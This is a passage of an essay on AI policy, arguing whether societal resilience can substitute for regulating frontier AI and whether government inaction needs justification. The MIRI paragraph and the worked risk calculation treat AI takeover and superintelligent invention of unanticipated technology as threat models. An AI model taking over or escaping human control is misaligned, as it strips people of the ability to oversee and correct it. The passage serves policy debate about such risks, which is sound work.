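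This objection matters because a state should not use more force than it needs. If resilience were enough to protect people, a ban would be illegitimate even if it worked perfectly.

The MIRI paper argues that strengthening defences is not enough. For some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. Even where defenders will eventually win, attackers may get the new AI first and strike before anyone has fixed the weaknesses. And a superintelligence might invent kinds of technology that nobody has prepared for.

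For example, suppose a 10% risk of extinction consists of 4 percentage points from people who use AI to make pathogens and 6 points from AI that takes over. If resilience removed three quarters of the first and a tenth of the second, the remaining risk would be

4% × 0.25 + 6% × 0.9 = 6.4%.

This hypothetical reduction of 3.6 percentage points would be very valuable, but the remaining risk would still be more than three times Aaronson's 2%, the highest limit anyone quoted earlier has proposed.

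Resilience works better alongside regulation than in place of it. Anthropic's policy framework combines duties for developers with investment in society's ability to withstand attacks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI's framework similarly calls for government evaluation of models and a resilience strategy covering computing, biodefence and cybersecurity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) suggests a way to combine the two, by treating a pause as a real option where nobody can reduce the risks effectively and ethically. Better defences could then let governments relax some restrictions, particularly those aimed at misuse.

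### Does doing nothing need a justification?

Governments often treat intervention as the choice that needs defending and inaction as neutral. AP reports, for instance, that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Many people in the industry expect governments to deal with the problem. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers who think the companies have AI under control and AI workers who think regulation will fix it. It also cites a remark by Google's chief executive that the risk was pretty high, but that a higher risk would make humanity more likely to rally against it.

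The state is involved in AI development even if it doesn't step in. Its police protect data centres, its courts enforce the companies' contracts, and its competition law makes the companies wary of agreeing with each other to stop. A citizen who broke in and switched off a model that might kill everyone would be arrested. A government that uses force to protect a project owes an explanation to the people the project endangers.

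Opponents of intervention can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and that officials who block a model that would have cured a disease have actively kept patients from the cure. But this distinction excuses strangers more than people whose job is to protect others. Perez describes how Steven McCluskey became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Passengers walked by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. One might excuse a confused passenger but not a guard employed to watch the escalator, and a government is more like the guard. Druzin and colleagues note that a state's duty to protect life can include continuously supervising private activities that threaten it.

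Perez adds that pressing the button for no reason can also injure people. So the guard needs a reason whether they press it or not, and a government might have a good reason to wait. It could show that the risk was below an acceptable limit, or that stopping its own companies would help a more reckless country build the same system first. It would have to publish its evidence and let others challenge it, just as it would if it ordered companies to stop.
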